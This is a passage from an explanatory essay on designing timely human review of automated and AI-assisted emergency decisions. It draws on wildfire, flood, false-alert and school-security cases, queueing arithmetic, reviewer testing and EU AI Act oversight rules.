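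McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) identifies other weaknesses that the county could have fixed beforehand. Its main finding is that there was no single point of failure. The county's policies contradicted each other on who could decide to evacuate an area, its departments used systems that did not connect, and its emergency office had 37 staff for a county of about ten million people. FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response* notes that similar warnings followed the Woolsey fire of 2018.

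Much of the later debate was about the software. Issuing an evacuation order took 20 to 30 minutes, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts*. Genasys, which supplies the alert system, says that alerts in earlier fires went out an average of 40 to 60 minutes after they were requested. That figure excludes any delay before the request. Instant software would have saved west Altadena at most 25 of the 150 minutes.

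KABC's *CA Department of Justice launches civil rights investigation into Eaton Fire response* (2026) reports that California's attorney general opened a civil rights investigation in February 2026 into whether the delay broke state laws on race and disability discrimination. West Altadena is a historically Black community. Citygate found no sign that race, age or income had influenced the zones or the decisions, though its client was the county.

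### Kerr County

In the Texas flood of 4 July 2025, the first warning reached phones 98 minutes before the first emergency call about flooding. At 12:56 a.m., a National Weather Service forecaster wrote on a chat service for emergency officials that central Kerr County was an area to watch for flash floods, according to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026). The forecasters sent a flash flood warning to phones in part of the county at 1:14 a.m. The first emergency call about flooding came at 2:52 a.m., according to NewsNation's *Text timeline raises questions around Texas flood response* (2026).

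The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes a choice that may have weakened the 1:14 a.m. warning. The lowest level of flash flood warning does not set off phones. Because the area floods often, the local office had decided to issue all its flash flood warnings at a higher level that does. More people therefore received the warning, but they had less reason to think this flood would be worse than earlier ones.

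Kerrville had the opposite problem. At 3:33 a.m. the forecasters issued a river flood warning that predicted moderate flooding there, but that type of warning never sets off phones. The river reached flood stage at about 6:00. A phone alert at 3:33 would have given residents almost two and a half hours' notice, but the alert they received at 5:34 gave them about 26 minutes.

The forecasters also had limited and delayed information about the river. No gauge measures its south fork above Hunt, and the gauges they had reported every 15 minutes, with a further delay of six or seven minutes. When they called for a report from the ground, they did not reach the sheriff's office until 4:32, 100 minutes after people had begun calling the emergency number about the flood. They did not reach the county's emergency coordinator until 6:19.

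The county could also have warned people itself. Its CodeRED service sent messages to people who had signed up, while a federal system could reach every phone in an area. When county commissioners discussed adding the federal system in May 2021, one asked "What's the benefit?", according to Good Morning America. The Washington Post reported after the flood that the county had not used the federal system that morning.

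Dispatch audio in KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding* (2025) confirms that a firefighter asked for a CodeRED alert at 4:22 a.m. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. The evacuation alerts for Hunt went out at 4:40, according to NewsNation, although early reports had put the wait at 90 minutes. The manager of an inn at Hunt told KSAT that his phone got its first alert at 5:30, although the weather service had sent two to that area by then.

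In Kerr County, as in Altadena, most of the delay came before anyone asked for an alert. The county sent its message 108 minutes after the first emergency call, and 90 of those minutes passed before the request. Leaders have to sleep, but the county could have had someone on duty who was ready to act without them. If the dispatcher had been allowed to send an alert after, say, three calls about rising water, the county might have warned people more than an hour earlier.

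The inspector general did not judge which of these delays were avoidable, because the review covered only what the weather service did. The inspector general did note that some Kerr County officials had no account on the forecasters' chat service, and that two city officials have since asked for one. An account is easy to open, but it would not have helped officials who were asleep. A telephone number that somebody always answers at night would have been more useful.

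### Warnings sent by mistake

Making it easier to send a warning also makes it easier to send a wrong one. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a false alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American alerts, investigated and published its findings that April.

A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at a change of shift. The drill recording included the word "exercise" but also "This is not a drill". One employee took it as real, chose the live alert and clicked "yes" on the confirmation prompt. The agency let one person send such an alert alone, and the prompt was no safeguard against someone who believed a missile was coming.

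The state's adjutant general confirmed with the US military within about three minutes that there was no missile, so the review was fast. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Several things took up the time in between:

- Staff cancelled the alert after about five minutes, but this only stopped it from going to more phones. It told nothing to the people who already had it.
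- The agency had not prepared a text for a false alarm, so staff had to write one.
- Supervisors asked the federal emergency agency which kind of message to use, although they did not need its permission.
- The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20, which reached only those who thought to look there.

Afterwards the agency required two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. Requiring a second person makes a mistaken alert less likely but can delay a real one, while having a cancellation message ready does not delay alerts.

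Los Angeles County made a similar mistake two days after the Eaton Fire began. Just before 4 p.m. on 9 January 2025, phones throughout the county received an evacuation warning meant only for people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. In a letter to Congress, the county says it immediately cancelled the message, sent a clarification and looked for the cause. A report that May by Congressman Robert Garcia found that staff had marked the right area but that the software had probably failed to pass it on to the federal alert system. Genasys describes the cause as "a breakdown in alert targeting". Some phones received stray alerts again over the next day, which officials attributed to phone masts coming back into service.

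The wording made the mistake worse. According to the Los Angeles Times article *After millions got false fire warnings*, the message said that an evacuation warning had been issued "in your area". If it had named the fire and the district, someone 50 kilometres away could have seen that it was meant for other people. Naming the place therefore helps people who receive a warning by mistake as well as those in danger.

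In Denver in 2026, a fire department employee set off the city's tornado sirens by hand after a caller made an unconfirmed report of a tornado. The weather service had said that conditions could produce a tornado but had not warned of one. According to CBS News' *Denver tornado alarms sounded by mistake when official "skipped" protocols, officials say*, the employee meant well but skipped verifying the report. A call to the forecasters might have taken a minute. One family spent nearly an hour in their basement before they learned of the mistake. Sirens can't tell people that a warning was a mistake, so a city that uses them needs another channel, such as a phone alert, to cancel the warning.

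It was Denver's third improper alert of the year. In January a software fault sent a message meant for two blocks to the whole city, and in April an official accidentally sent a citywide alert about a robbery. The city deliberately lets staff of the emergency office, the airport and a fire department team set off the sirens, so that somebody can act quickly. After the latest mistake, the emergency office began to reconsider that policy. Restricting access would reduce mistakes, but it could also mean that nobody authorized to send a warning can be reached, as happened in Kerr County.

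### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, AI software flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was holding an empty crisp packet. The software, Omnilert, scans security camera images for weapons and sends suspicious images to trained staff. According to The Baltimore Banner, the staff notify the police if they validate the alert, and nothing more is supposed to happen if they cancel it.

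The staff did their job quickly. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

1. At 7:04 p.m. the software sent the alert.
2. By 7:06 the school system's safety staff and a police department colleague had looked at the image and cancelled the alert.
3. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he rang the local police station.
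4. At 7:23 the first officers arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). He was unhurt.

Maryland's inspector general for education found no bias in the software. Allen's hand movement, rather than the packet, set off the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general also called for more training with the technology. That training matters more for the handover than for reading images, because the reviewers had read the image correctly.

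The principal was on the list for both alerts and cancellations but received them only for information. Sending the cancellation was not enough because the procedure did not require the principal to confirm having seen it before calling anyone. Some of the doubt was lost with each call, and the officers received a report of an armed person, although it came from a machine's guess that people had already rejected. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo gained authority in much the same way.

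The principal may still have been right to worry, since somebody at a school can know things that a reviewer looking at one image does not. But the officers should have been told that software had flagged a student, that staff had cancelled the alert at 7:06, and why the principal was calling anyway. They could still have come, and might have kept their guns holstered while they asked the student what he was holding.

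### Cameras and chatbots

AI has an established role in detecting wildfires. In California, the state fire agency and the University of California San Diego use software that looks for smoke in images from more than 1,000 mountain cameras. When it flags possible smoke, staff at a command centre check the camera and decide whether to send crews. In the first two months of a trial in 2023, the agency said, the software found 77 fires before anyone called the emergency number. Reuters described one that started in a forest east of San Diego at 3 a.m., when few people were awake to see it. The software alerted a fire captain, who sent about 60 firefighters, and they put the fire out within 45 minutes.

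A trained person can often tell smoke from fog or dust in seconds, so human confirmation suits this task as long as staff can keep up with the false alarms. If each of 1,200 cameras gave one false alarm every ten days, staff would have 120 images a day to check, which would take two hours at a minute each. That is manageable if the alarms are spread evenly, but on a windy day, when a real fire is most dangerous, dust could set off many cameras at once.

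Earlier detection would have done little for west Altadena, since people knew about the Eaton Fire within minutes. Software could help more after detection, for example by mapping emergency calls and flagging any zone where several people report fire but nobody has sent a warning. A simple fixed rule could do this without AI.

Emergency managers have also begun to use chatbots to write warnings. Most agencies do not allow this, but experts told Grist that it is already widespread and that staff often use their own accounts. One county official in Alabama published an incorrect graphic, made with a chatbot, showing where Hurricane Isaias might bring a jet of violent wind.

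The case for using chatbots is that many officials write poor warnings. A county in New Mexico sent a flood alert that told people to evacuate but did not say who had sent it or who should leave. Jeannette Sutton, who researches disaster messages at the University at Albany, used a specialised model from the company EM1 to revise it. In a few seconds, the model produced a clearer text, with blanks for the location and the evacuation area.

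Filling in those blanks is the hard part. The model could improve the wording, but only someone who knew where the water was could name the place, and at Altadena choosing the zones took time. A general chatbot might fill in the blanks itself with a place that sounds right. A template gives staff most of the benefit of the model's wording, and somebody can check it months before the flood. EM1 has contracts with about 100 public bodies, but none uses it to automate extreme weather alerts yet. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in a Michigan county, said he would let a chatbot draft his message but would want to control when and how it was sent.

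### Whether people stop listening

Officials often delay a warning because they fear that people will ignore the next one if this one is wrong. After the mistaken sirens, a Denver resident told CBS News that her trust was gone and she feared people would stop taking the sirens seriously. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in tornado warnings. In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms.

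| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dow and Cutter (1998) | Decisions to evacuate for two hurricanes in the Carolinas in one summer | The false alarm for the first had little effect on the second |
| Simmons and Sutter (2009) | Tornado deaths in areas with more and fewer false alarms | Deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher |
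| Trainor and colleagues (2015) | Survey answers and local false alarm records | People took less protective action where more warnings had been false |
| Lim and colleagues (2019) | Four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states | The local share of false alarms did not predict protective action |

The two studies that found an effect are hard to dismiss, especially the one that counted deaths. But people in both surveys had a poor idea of how many local warnings had been false, so it is unclear how the false alarm rate could have changed their behaviour. Something else about those areas, such as weaker houses or more tornadoes at night, might explain part of the difference. Lim and colleagues even found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

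In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), slightly reducing false alarms did not make people noticeably more likely to follow advice, but telling them the probability of the danger did. Stating the uncertainty in a warning may therefore protect trust better than delaying the warning.

False alarms probably do make people in some places less likely to follow later warnings, but the effect is too small to justify holding back a warning when lives are at risk. Suppose that 70 per cent of a town's 10,000 people leave when officials tell them to, and that one needless evacuation would reduce this to 68 per cent. Another 200 people would stay at home next time, whereas waiting an hour to be certain could leave all 10,000 without a warning this time.

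These studies are about forecasts that did not come true, and people may judge an operator's mistake more harshly. After the Hawaii alert, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention read thousands of Twitter posts. More people wrote after the correction that they distrusted the authorities and had not known how to shelter. The posts show anger in the first hour, but they can't show whether the same people would ignore a later alert.

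### What a cancellation needs

A cancellation has to reach everyone who got the original message, through an equally noticeable channel. In Hawaii, people whose phones had sounded an alarm needed a second alarm, because a post on social media was not enough. The cancellation also has to reach police, hospitals, schools and broadcasters, who may have passed the warning on. The easiest way to keep track of recipients is to have the software store them with each alert, along with the channels used.

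Staff should draft the cancellation message before they need it. When Los Angeles County mistakenly sent an evacuation warning to people who did not need to leave, the cancellation could have read: "Los Angeles County: our 4 p.m. evacuation warning went to you by mistake. You do not need to leave. People near the Kenneth Fire should still get ready." The last sentence matters because the warning was correct for people near the fire, who might otherwise stop preparing to leave.

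One person on each shift, and a deputy, should have the authority to cancel a warning without asking anyone. They need a rule for what counts as enough evidence, because cancelling a real warning can be worse than sending a false one. During Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, the military confirmed at 8:10 that there was no missile, which would have met any sensible rule. When the evidence is weaker, an organisation can tell people that it is checking the report and that they should stay sheltered until a stated time.

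Finally, somebody has to confirm that the cancellation arrived. Nobody can check ten million phones, but staff in different districts can check their own, and a broadcaster can confirm by telephone. Each of the few people who might send armed officers should have to reply. If the principal at Kenwood has not replied within a minute, a reviewer can ring the school and then the police dispatcher, so that any later report arrives with the cancellation attached.

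## Designing a review that fits the window

An organisation can save minutes of the kind lost at Altadena and in Kerr County by designing its review beforehand, in this order:

1. Work out when the danger will arrive.
2. Subtract the time needed to carry out the action. The remainder is the window.
3. Sort cases by how much the action costs and how easily someone can undo it.
4. Choose one question that a reviewer can answer in the window.
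5. Name the reviewer and a deputy.
6. Decide what happens if neither of them answers.
7. Set a time when the action expires or someone reconsiders it, and a date for a full review.

### The choices at each step

A forecast usually gives a range of arrival times. Planning for the earliest rather than the most likely protects more people but leaves less time to check the estimate. A town can do some of both by taking a minor precaution in time for the earliest arrival and holding back a major one while it checks the estimate. The clock should start when the estimate reaches the organisation, as it does at American nuclear plants, because any time the alert sits unread is lost from the window.

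Planners tend to underestimate how long an action takes, so staff should time it in drills and use one of the slower results. If the average drill takes 8 minutes but one in ten takes more than 12, 12 is the safer figure. They should also include the time the public needs to respond. If subtracting these times from the window leaves none for review, the organisation has to rely on a trigger.

Four categories are probably enough for sorting cases, because staff have to remember them under pressure.

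| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Act at once and review afterwards (sending one fire engine) | Get a quick second look first (a public alert, which people cannot unread) |
| Costly | Take a smaller step now and review the rest (closing a railway line) | Prepare, but wait for confirmation (an armed boarding) |

An evacuation is hard to classify because it is costly, but missing the chance to evacuate is irreversible. Such cases need a full comparison of acting and waiting, which planners can do months in advance.

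The reviewer needs a question they can answer in the time available. A firefighter with a view of Canyon Road can say within ten minutes whether the fire has crossed it, but nobody can judge the whole forecast that quickly. A good question has a yes-or-no answer, depends on something the machine did not use, and would change the action. A broader question would catch more kinds of error, but it takes longer, and the experiments on reliance suggest that hurried people often fall back on the machine's answer. The reviewer can still report any other fault they notice, and they don't need to see the AI's map before looking at the road.

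*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people, train them and give them time. It warns that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. The reviewer therefore needs authority to stop the action. The reviewer should also be awake and on shift, because an expert at home may know more but take longer to reach.

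If the reviewer and the deputy each answer in time 90 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, only 1 alert in 100 goes unanswered. More go unanswered if both use the same telephone network or are dealing with the same emergency. Calling both at once saves a few minutes, but each may leave the question to the other, so the process needs a rule that whoever accepts the question first must answer it.

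The default when no reviewer answers in time should depend on the possible harm from acting and from not acting, weighed against the odds, as for the machines that act alone. Acting by default protects people when nobody can be reached, though busy reviewers may learn to let the time expire. Not acting is a suitable default for the armed boarding. "I can't tell" should count as no answer, because otherwise a reviewer who is unsure may feel obliged to guess.

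Each emergency measure needs a default for what happens if its time limit passes without a review. A frozen bank account should reopen if nobody renews the freeze, but an evacuation order should stay in force until someone has checked that it is safe to return. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, EU law will require police who use AI to search recorded images for a suspect's face to request authorisation from a court or similar authority beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. The article sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so a slow authority could leave an unapproved search running.

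Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, but there seems to be no published trial of the whole.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Timing the danger and the action | Arithmetic, and the timelines of real emergencies |
| Sorting by cost and reversibility | Decision theory, and practice in markets and courts |
| Preparing while someone reviews | A hospital trial in which stroke teams started sooner |
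| One answerable question | Analogy with the asteroid of 2004 and with naval officers' methods |
| A named reviewer and deputy | Analogy with fire commands and nuclear plants |
| A default for silence | Analogy with systems that act unless someone vetoes them |
| Expiry and a later review by someone else | Analogy with courts, and experiments on people who stick to their own decisions |

### Thirty minutes to decide on an evacuation

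Suppose that at 7:00 p.m. an AI model forecasts that a wildfire will reach a district of a county between 9:10 and 10:00. The county plans for 9:10. Residents need 90 minutes to leave, and staff need 10 minutes to send an evacuation order, so staff must start sending it by 7:30, which leaves a window of 30 minutes.

The model's forecast starts from a satellite image that seems to show fire west of Canyon Road. If the fire has crossed the road, nothing will slow it before it reaches the houses. If it hasn't, it will arrive later than the model predicts. The county therefore asks the reviewer only whether the fire has crossed. The duty officer at the emergency office keeps time, the fire department's analyst is the reviewer, and a battalion chief from a neighbouring district is the deputy.

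| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Duty officer | Sends a prepared warning to get ready, then calls the analyst |
| 7:03 | Duty officer | Calls the deputy if the analyst has not picked up |
| 7:06 | Analyst or deputy | Has accepted the question by now |
| 7:06 to 7:18 | The same person | Radios the crew nearest the road and looks at a mountain camera |
| 7:18 | The same person | Answers yes, no or "I can't tell" |
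| 7:18 to 7:23 | Incident commander | Adjusts the zones and the exit roads |
| 7:23 to 7:25 | Duty officer | Reads the zones back to the commander |
| 7:25 | Duty officer | Starts sending the order, unless the answer was no |
| 7:30 | | The window closes |

Only 12 of the 30 minutes go to the check, and the last five are in reserve. Dropping the reserve would give the reviewer more time, but a single misdialled number would then make the order late. The county could also save time by agreeing the zones beforehand.

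If the analyst confirms the crossing at 7:12, nobody needs to wait until 7:25. The commander and the duty officer take their seven minutes, and the order reaches phones at 7:29. Residents then have at least 101 minutes to leave.

If the analyst answers no at 7:15 because the crew can see the whole road and it is clear, the duty officer holds the order. The warning stays in force, since the fire may still cross. Someone runs the model again from the fire's observed position to get a new arrival time and window. The crew stays where it can see the road, and if it reports a crossing, the order goes out without another review. The commander looks at the case again at 7:45 and cancels the warning only when the new forecast no longer shows a threat to the district.

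If nobody answers, or the answer is "I can't tell", the evacuation order goes out at 7:25. If a needless evacuation does a twentieth of the harm that a timely one prevents, sending the order is better whenever the chance that the fire is coming exceeds about 5 per cent. This default is easy to defend if such forecasts have come true one time in four in the county's tests.

A care home in the same district needs a different default. If moving its residents needlessly did half as much harm as a timely move prevents, the chance would have to exceed one in three to justify moving them, so one in four is not enough. Staff would use the 30 minutes to prepare the residents and bring ambulances to the door while the county kept trying to reach a reviewer.

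At 8:30 the commander has to decide whether to continue the order. If the commander is too busy to answer, the order stays in effect. The next week, a fire officer from another county examines the forecast, the answer and the times, including cases in which the analyst held the order and the fire did not arrive.

The procedure depends on the model's estimated arrival time, and no allocation of minutes can remove that weakness. If the fire actually arrives at 8:15, an order at 7:25 leaves residents too little time. The warning therefore goes out before the check, and a report of a burning house in the district should trigger the order at once.

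### When alerts queue

On a bad night, the analyst may receive one alert after another. Suppose that 12 alerts arrive each hour on average, at random times, and that a review takes 4 minutes on average but varies widely. One reviewer can handle 15 an hour, which looks sufficient. For this kind of queue, the average review time in minutes, including the wait, is:

60 ÷ (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour) = 60 ÷ (15 − 12) = 20

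The review takes only 4 of those 20 minutes. The reviewer finishes 1 − e^(−10/20), or about 39 per cent, of alerts within 10 minutes. If every alert has a 10-minute window, the default applies to the other 61 per cent.

| Arrangement | Average review time | Finished within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 12 alerts an hour | 20 minutes | 39% |
| One reviewer, 14 alerts an hour | 60 minutes | 15% |
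| Two reviewers sharing a queue, 12 alerts an hour | 4.8 minutes | 88% |
| Two reviewers sharing a queue, 14 alerts an hour | 5.1 minutes | 86% |
| One reviewer, 12 alerts an hour, 2 minutes each | 3.3 minutes | 95% |
| One reviewer, with half of the 12 alerts needing no review | 6.7 minutes | 78% |

With one reviewer, going from 12 to 14 alerts an hour triples the time, because the reviewer then has almost no chance to clear the queue after a busy spell. At 12 alerts an hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the shift. That idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager might mistake it for spare capacity.

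A second reviewer solves the problem but costs another salary. Halving the review time works slightly better, provided the quicker check still catches errors, which is another reason to choose a narrow question. Two reviewers should share one queue. If each had a separate list of six alerts an hour, the average time would be 6.7 minutes instead of 4.8, because one could be idle while alerts waited for the other.

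These are long-run averages. A surge of 14 alerts an hour that lasts only one evening would produce waits shorter than an hour, because the queue takes a long time to build up. The averages also assume that alerts arrive at random, so waits would be longer in a fire or a flood, where one event sets off many alerts together. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the average wait with one reviewer and 12 alerts an hour would be 12 minutes instead of 20. A standard form that stops a few cases from dragging on can therefore help as much as working faster.

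Reviewers can also take the alert whose window closes soonest and drop any whose window has closed. A service that can't afford a permanent second reviewer can call one in when, say, three alerts are waiting. That person has to be close by, because the queue will keep growing until they arrive.

### Labels that survive copying

A reviewer can trace a claim only if its source is still visible. After AI rewrote the false report about the Chinese ship, its source was no longer visible. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* also reports that a January 2026 Pentagon strategy aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, so this could happen in many offices.

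A heading, a coloured box or a note in the file's properties disappears when someone copies a paragraph. It is safer to put the origin into the sentence itself. In the ship's case, that could have been: "A chatbot identified the cargo as nuclear components from the ship's manifest. No cargo specialist has checked this." The words stay with the claim when someone pastes, translates or reads it aloud. But an editor, or an AI told to tidy the text, may cut them because they sound clumsy, so the report's template needs some protection as well:

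- Beside each main finding, a field gives who or what made the claim, from which record, when, and who has checked it.
- The software does not release a report while any of these fields is empty.
- Only a named person who has checked the claim can change "unchecked" to "checked", and that person has to enter what they checked it against.
- After any rewriting, someone compares the findings with the previous version and restores missing labels.
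- A summary carries over the label of the least-checked claim that its conclusion depends on.

The label should describe the claim, not just the wording. An analyst may use AI to correct the grammar of a finding that three specialists have confirmed, or may retype a chatbot's guess by hand. Readers would soon ignore an "AI-assisted" label if it appeared on both, or on every document.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though the 2026 amendments, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, allowed four more months for systems already on the market. The law firm Cobalt notes that a voluntary code of practice accompanies the duty. The mark can help to identify a machine-made image or text, but it may not survive retyping and does not show a commander which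 sentence in a report is unchecked.

The method described here is based on how one false report gained authority, and nobody seems to have tested it in a working intelligence office. An office could easily test it during an exercise by putting 20 labelled claims into draft reports, letting staff process them as usual, and counting how many labels reach the final readers.

### Rehearsing with wrong estimates

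Airports have long tested their screeners with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, waits for the screener to respond, and then reveals that the weapon was not real. An emergency office can test its reviewers in a similar way by mixing correct estimates with planted wrong ones, such as a fire map built on yesterday's satellite image or a cargo identification that the manifest contradicts.

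The planted errors should resemble those the system makes. An obvious error, such as a fire mapped in the middle of a lake, would test only whether the reviewer was paying attention. Some exercises should also include a correct estimate that looks odd, because a reviewer who expects tricks may start to reject everything. In other exercises, the reviewer can deliberately not respond, so that staff practise calling the deputy and using the default.

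A few tests cannot measure a reviewer precisely. If someone catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 36 and 81 per cent. If they catch 30 of 50, the range narrows to 45–74 per cent. An office can pool several reviewers' results to judge its procedure, and use individual results mainly for training.

Planting errors also changes how many errors reviewers catch. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Regular planted errors may keep reviewers more alert, but the catch rate in a drill with many errors will be higher than in ordinary work, when wrong estimates are rare.

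Somebody might act on an estimate planted as a test. Simulated attacks reached live missile-warning screens in 1962 and 1979, and Hawaii's false alert began as a drill. The person who plants an estimate should therefore sit beside the person who could send an alert, and the exercise should use a copy of the alert system that can't reach the public. Nobody should plant an estimate during a real emergency.

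### Records that reveal a formality

Four figures, collected in drills and in real use, show whether a review still does anything.

| Record | How to measure it | Sign that approval has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | From the estimate's arrival, with the time spent on the check logged separately | Reviewers approve faster than anyone could open the source record |
| Rate of overruling | Share of estimates that reviewers reject or change | Far below the machine's known error rate |
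| Errors caught | Share of planted and later-discovered errors that reviewers rejected | No higher than the share of correct estimates that they rejected |
| Late answers | Share that arrive after the window closes, or never | High or rising, with nobody complaining because the default does the work |

The number of errors caught is the most useful of the four measures, as long as the office compares it with the number of correct estimates that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejects 8 per cent of wrong estimates and 7 per cent of right ones is hardly telling them apart, although an overall rejection rate of 7 per cent might look like healthy scepticism.

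The rate at which reviewers overrule the algorithm is easier to collect but also easier to misread. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) describes guidance from European and British data protection authorities, which warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions count as fully automated. This makes sense for a poor algorithm, but if an algorithm is right 99 times in 100, a careful reviewer will seldom disagree, and a manager who demanded more disagreement would be pushing reviewers to overrule correct answers.

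It is therefore better to compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers overrule 0.5 per cent of its estimates, they catch at most one error in twenty. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time and reviewers catch half of the errors, they should overrule about five estimates in 200. The chance that such reviewers would approve all 200 is less than 1 per cent, so 200 approvals in a row are good reason to check how the reviewers are working.

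Other signs can be found from timestamps alone. Approvals may speed up as the queue grows, or take equally long for easy and difficult cases. These patterns can have innocent explanations; an experienced reviewer may recognise a common type of case immediately, for example. Watching a few reviews, or asking what the reviewer looked at, will usually show whether there is a problem.

Someone also has to act on these records. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs in real time from those who monitor the system's performance over weeks and can retrain it or change the task. A reviewer who rejects the same kind of bad map every night is doing the job well, but the county still needs someone to fix the system that produces those maps.

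### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

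Whether the county's fire model would be high-risk in Europe depends on what it produces. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give three examples:

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Models how a wildfire may spread, without any link to sending crews | Not high-risk |
| Predicts the spread, and also dispatches crews or clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk, even if people decide |
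| Prepares information for placing crews in advance, which analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm | Exempt, as a preparatory task |

Adding a line such as "send four engines to Canyon Road" could therefore bring the same forecast under Article 14. A recommendation looks hard to distinguish from preparatory information, since a commander confirms both. The draft guidelines also classify software as high-risk if it monitors emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, even though the call-taker decides. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

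The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If the second person does not answer, the default is to take no action. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is treated as disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match may do the most harm in these settings.

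The two checks may also be less independent than they seem. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. If each person would catch 60 per cent of wrong matches and they judged independently, both would approve 16 per cent of the wrong matches. If the second person always followed the first, both would approve 40 per cent. Having the second person compare the faces before seeing the first person's verdict would reduce this risk.

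Article 14 leaves most of the design to the organisation. It does not set a time limit for a review or the share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Outside biometric identification, it does not specify what happens when no reviewer responds. This flexibility is reasonable in a law that covers both exam marking and ambulance dispatch, but an organisation could formally comply with a review that never finishes in time.

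*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that future compliance tests will range from checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists. An experiment would show whether people press it when they should, but it requires expertise in testing with human participants, which a small emergency service is unlikely to have. Planting errors is a smaller experiment that the service could run itself.

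None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to EUR-Lex. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency dispatch and biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

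A provider that sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a separate deadline of August 2030 for older systems that public authorities use. Military systems are exempt, so Article 14 would not have governed a case like the Chinese ship even in Europe.

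### Whether oversight rules do harm

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such rules can make matters worse. He found that most research suggests people cannot do what the policies expect, because they accept wrong advice, override good advice and get little help from explanations. But he also found that the policies make officials and the public feel that a faulty algorithm is safe to use.

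The second flaw also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who check its output. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the investigators deserved some criticism, but that the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible. An emergency service could likewise blame a dispatcher who had 30 seconds to approve an estimate that proved wrong.

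Green's alternative has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, which would have to be approved before the agency could use the algorithm. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it often, Green would have them improve it or stop using it.

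This last point is too strong for some emergencies. Green draws much of his evidence from courts and policing, where a judge who doubts a prediction of future crime has no quick way to test it. But someone can check a fire map by looking at the road. Even an estimate that is wrong three times out of four can be valuable if it points to a serious danger and a person can check it in two minutes, as the astronomers did with their asteroid.

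Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Article 14 is not meant to make up for a bad system, since it deals in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management. That answers part of the criticism, but a buyer may still treat having a reviewer as proof that the system is safe, and the other requirements are also delayed to 2027.

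Gaube and colleagues accept much of what Green says about how oversight fails, but they define it more strictly, counting it as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is close to Green's own demand for evidence, and he agrees that better design could improve oversight to some extent. Gaube and colleagues still disagree with Green about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision, which is sound advice for a system that an agency can choose not to buy. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that an analyst can open on their own, without a purchase or public approval. For that case, the agency needs a standing rule about which actions nobody may take on an unchecked answer.
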